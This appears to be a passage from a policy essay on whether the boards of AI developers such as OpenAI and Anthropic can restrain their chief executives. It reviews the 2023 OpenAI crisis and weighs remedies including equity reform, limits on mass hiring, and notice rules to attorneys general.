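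One failure by a half-empty board cannot show that every board would fail. Toner and McCauley also had a personal reason to believe the task was impossible, since that would excuse some of their errors. Lévesque's comparison is broader, but a structure could reduce commercial pressure without overcoming it. Her conclusion that companies resolve "any" tension in favor of commercial interests is also too strong. OpenAI gave up revenue when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, though its managers may have made that decision without the board.

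Others think a board could hold if an outsider could enforce the company's mission. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that independent evaluators can currently inspect and warn but cannot stop anything, and they propose a supervisor who can. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains why this might help a board as well as restrain it. A negotiator who cannot legally make a concession is harder to push into making it. If OpenAI's directors had needed a state official's consent to hand over control, their resignations alone would not have met the staff's demands, and the staff's threat to leave by Tuesday would have been less useful.

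But an enforcer who can stop a bad settlement still can't make researchers stay. An official who saw a charity losing nearly all its staff might well have told the directors to take Altman back. Private enforcement has not worked so far either, since Musk's lawsuit failed (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

Toner and McCauley's view of how reliable boards are seems the most accurate of these, though it understates how much a board can gain by preparing. A well-prepared board could win some of these fights, but the public cannot count on it to win the most important one.

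### Remedies outside the board

Changes to employees' equity would address the pressure that the board reforms affect least. Staff could receive more of their pay in cash or sell small amounts of stock every quarter, so that the dismissal of a chief executive could not endanger most of their savings. The directors could also have waited for the Thrive sale to close before removing Altman. But the buyers would then have bought shares at an $86 billion valuation while the board was planning to dismiss him, and might have had good grounds to sue.

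Punishing people who leave would be a mistake. OpenAI's old exit terms, which threatened former employees' equity if they criticised the company, show how easily management can use such provisions to silence staff. The staff's ability to leave also restrains managers. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that AI companies respond to criticism partly because they fear that employees will decide the company is doing wrong and become harder to keep. In 2023 employees used this power against a board trying to supervise a chief executive, but they might one day use it to support such a board.

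Supplier contracts are easier to change. OpenAI could have asked Microsoft to guarantee computing power at agreed prices for a year after any change of chief executive. Microsoft would probably have charged for the promise or refused it, since OpenAI had few alternatives. OpenAI has since signed large contracts with other suppliers, including Oracle and Amazon, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. But long contracts commit the company to payments it can meet only by growing.

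Limits on hiring whole teams would weaken the threat of a mass departure, which decided the crisis. An investor could agree not to hire more than, say, 5% of a developer's staff within 90 days of a change of chief executive. This would face legal difficulties because California voids most restraints on changing jobs, and many agreements not to hire are illegal under American competition law. In 2010 the Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies stop agreeing not to approach one another's employees. A short, narrow clause in a genuine investment agreement would have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge than a general ban.

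Regulators could also use merger law to slow mass hiring from a rival. In 2024 Britain's competition regulator decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team counted as a merger it could review, although it cleared the deal. If regulators required a waiting period before a company could hire most of a rival's staff, nobody could offer 770 people immediate jobs. Researchers could still leave one at a time, which matters if their employer is behaving dangerously.

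Attorneys general can do the most before a crisis. None publicly intervened during the five-day crisis in November 2023, and a state office would struggle to understand such a dispute over a weekend. Since 2016, the Hershey Trust has had to notify Pennsylvania's attorney general before appointing new directors. A similar rule at the OpenAI Foundation, with a 30-day wait before a new majority could take office, would give the state time to ask why the old majority was leaving. During the wait, the departing directors would have to stay on, or a caretaker would have to run the board.

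Wiblin reports that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would take away states' power to halt a model because it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including through a court order. Only the federal Commerce Secretary could seek such an order, from a single court in Washington, and it would expire after 45 days. His account relies on leaked text, which may change, and it is unclear whether the ban would apply to an attorney general enforcing a charity's purpose. If it did, Anthropic would have helped to remove one of the few outside supports available to a rival's board.

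Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that a company can adopt reforms like these in order, first publishing who holds the power to stop, then giving an outsider that power by contract, and finally accepting it as law. Only the last two steps would have helped OpenAI's directors, because publishing who holds the power does not stop anyone from leaving.

### Whether the pressures have grown

Much more money is at stake in late 2026. Anthropic's market value passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading, about 23 times OpenAI's value in the 2023 share sale. Financial Express lists each founder's holding at 241 million to 245 million shares, worth about $27 billion at the opening price of $111.50. The founders have pledged most of that to charity, but other employees also have a lot of wealth that depends on the share price.

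A stock market listing changes how employees' wealth in company shares affects a board. Once employees can sell on the open market, no single investor can cancel their sale. But companies commonly bar staff from selling for up to six months after a listing, so the first months are a particularly bad time to dismiss a popular chief executive. Staff and journalists would also see the damage immediately in the share price, and stockholders could bring securities lawsuits that private investors in OpenAI could not easily have brought in 2023. OpenAI may soon face these pressures. In July 2026 Asianet Newsable reported that the company could list before the end of the year.

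Spending commitments have grown even faster. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in Anthropic's filing. Mowshowitz puts its total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Directors who delayed a profitable model would have to consider how the company would pay for these commitments. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also claims in the filing that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, which would make a long pause harder to defend to stockholders.

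Some pressures have eased. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026. Lévesque notes that it had an operating loss of only $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months. Anthropic could therefore last far longer than OpenAI could have in 2023 if an investor withheld funding. Employees who have read about the year's escaped agents may also be more willing to support a board that raises a safety concern.

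If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the Trust, their votes could make a mass resignation unnecessary. In the bargaining example, the Trust's directors would then have no power to hold out, whatever they thought of the depleted company. They would need to win over some of the founders or many of the employees before acting.

No AI developer's controlling board is publicly known to have overruled its chief executive since November 2023. The closest example is the SSC's two formal requests for delay, but the public does not know whether Altman opposed them. Christiano's public criticism of the industry was one director's opinion, not a board decision.

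If a board never publicly overrules its chief executive, the chief executive may be accepting its objections in private, or the board may not be raising any. To tell these cases apart, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish that number.
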